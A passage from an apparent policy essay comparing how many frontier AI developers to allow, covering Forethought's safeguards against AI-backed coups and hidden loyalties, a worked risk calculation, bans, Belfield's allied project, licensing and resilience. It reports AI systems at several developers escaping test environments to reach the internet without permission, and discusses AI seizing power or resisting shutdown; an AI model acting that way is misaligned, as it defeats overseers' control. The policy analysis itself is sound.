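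Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their models to refuse to help with a coup, outside auditors to check the models for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems. Forethought's paper on a single project adds economic safeguards. The leading developer might have to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. A central project could be limited to training and testing models, while private companies adapted and sold them.

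Some of these safeguards conflict with security, because each rival that buys a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. Forethought also doubts that rules would restrain a single project once it had enormous power. A company with competitors has to keep selling to customers, but a government can repeal a rule that requires a monopoly to do so.

Forethought thinks racing may be less harmful than it looks, because companies also compete to seem responsible and regulators can restrain them. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that companies are backing away from their commitments, and Congress has not passed a law that would restrain the race.

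### A worked example

Suppose each developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic accident, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that all of them avoid one is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one accident is 5.9 per cent. With ten developers, it is 18.3 per cent.

Now add a 2 per cent chance that someone uses AI to seize power when there are ten developers. The chance of one catastrophe or the other becomes 19.9 per cent. Three developers are safer overall only if their own risk of seized power is below about 15 per cent. All these inputs are invented, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

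| Assumption | Three are safer if their risk of seized power is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 15% |
| Ten developers race, which raises each one's accident risk to 4% | 31% |
| About half of each developer's accident risk comes from a cause they all share | 9% |
| All of it does | 2% |
| Four of the ten are abroad and ignore the limit | 8% |
| Seized power is ten times as bad as an accident | 3% |
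| An accident is ten times as bad as seized power | Any level |

Racing between companies strengthens the case for having few developers, but the case is weaker if accidents at different companies share a cause. If every company uses the same flawed training method, a tenth company adds little to the danger the first already created. There is some evidence of shared causes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI systems at more than one leading developer had recently broken out of their test environments and reached the internet without permission.

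The last two rows matter most to the disagreement among safety researchers. Somebody who thinks an accident could kill everyone might accept a high risk of dictatorship to prevent one, while somebody who expects accidents to be survivable and an AI-backed dictatorship to be permanent would accept almost no risk of dictatorship. Forethought's researchers put the chance of doom from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. They say this is lower than many people's estimates, and it helps explain why they worry more about concentrated power.

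Developers also differ in how careful they are, which the example ignores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Suppose three careless developers each have a 5 per cent risk of an accident and seven careful ones each have a 0.5 per cent risk. The risk of at least one accident is 14.3 per cent among the three careless developers and 3.4 per cent among the seven careful ones. A government that licensed the companies with the largest data centres might well include xAI, whose parent company owns the largest.

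Mistral disputes its grade. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, and warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Officials would have to settle that dispute before they could use a safety test to choose the careful developers. Still, permits would at least depend on how careful a company was, unlike places in a quota filled by size.

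### What safety advocates want instead

AI safety campaigners disagree about how many AI developers there should be, with answers ranging from none to an unlimited number.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks nobody should build superintelligence with present methods, and the Sanders-Casar bill would write a similar ban into law. On this view, limiting the field to three developers would not reduce the risk enough. If each developer had an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, three would have a combined risk of 87.5 per cent, but even one would be far too dangerous. A ban would also have to cover other countries, so it depends on a treaty and on inspectors who can find hidden training runs.

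Belfield's proposal would reduce the number of groups developing the most advanced models "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". The United States, allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and the leading companies would together build a shared data centre, probably on American soil, and train a pilot model there. If that went well, they would build a larger centre every year or two. Governments would still allow other companies to compete, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, while everyone else waited for the older ones. Licensed companies in each country would run the finished models, much as power stations use fuel from a central enrichment plant.

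Belfield compares the allied project with leaving AI to private companies or giving it to one government. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse. He ranks it second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, but he gives a good reason for the one on misuse: a leader would find it hard to plan a surprise attack or a coup while several governments and companies were watching.

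The allies' protection would be fairly weak, however. Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions, while allies could object or leave. Lutnick's order of June 2026 also applied to allied countries, so allies would probably ask for a veto. One of Belfield's ideas for controlling chips could give them one, because the chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key.

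Cheaper training is a bigger problem for his plan. In 2024 he expected the largest training runs to need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, which only a few companies or governments could afford. He acknowledged that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal. Algorithms have improved that much, and Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's models suggests that a company with older chips could stay close to the frontier. The project would then spend the money without gaining a monopoly.

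Forethought has since studied an international version in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as work in progress. One note in the series tentatively favours such a project. So even researchers who fear concentrated power may accept a single project if enough governments share control.

Supporters of licensing, such as Anderljung and colleagues, would not fix the number of developers, and Ball would not require developers to have a licence. Under his plan, a government commission would license private certifiers, which would compete for developers' business and audit each developer once a year. Developers of open-weight models could have their own certifier, with standards suited to them.

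Ball's main objection to a single regulator is that groups outside the AI industry would capture it, which worries him more than capture by AI companies. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all stand to lose work to AI, and a single agency would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check every answer. He thinks legislators should settle such conflicts in the open.

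When certifiers compete, a developer can choose the most lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and a developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose its protection from lawsuits. These safeguards are sensible, but the commission would need experts who could recognise a bad audit, and Ball doubts that Congress would pay for enough of them at a regulator.

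Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on what happens after a model exists. They expect people and organisations to adapt to AI more slowly than AI improves, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. Examples of resilience include hospitals that can keep working during a cyberattack and software companies that fix flaws quickly. In an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. Anthropic's customers experienced a small version of this problem when Fable was unavailable for 18 days, and they would have had fewer alternatives if there had been only two other suppliers.

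Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. After an attack, a hospital can restore its records and other hospitals can prepare for similar attacks. Resilience helps much less against an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, which are the dangers that make Soares want a ban. Still, better defences would be useful however many developers there were, and people can start building them without a licensing law.

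A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, is good evidence that safety campaigners and the leading AI companies are not one lobby, as critics of licensing sometimes treat them. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, says that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" and weakened its safety pledges while racing to build AI that improves itself. It calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement gained over 1,000 signatures within a week, and that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public, the day after the statement was published.

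Soares signed the statement, as did Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns under the name Beff Jezos for building AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also highlights another signer, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, whose company depends on open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to oppose strict rules. The signers agree that Anthropic should not be trusted with so much power, but the statement proposes no policy, and Soares and Verdon are unlikely to agree on one.
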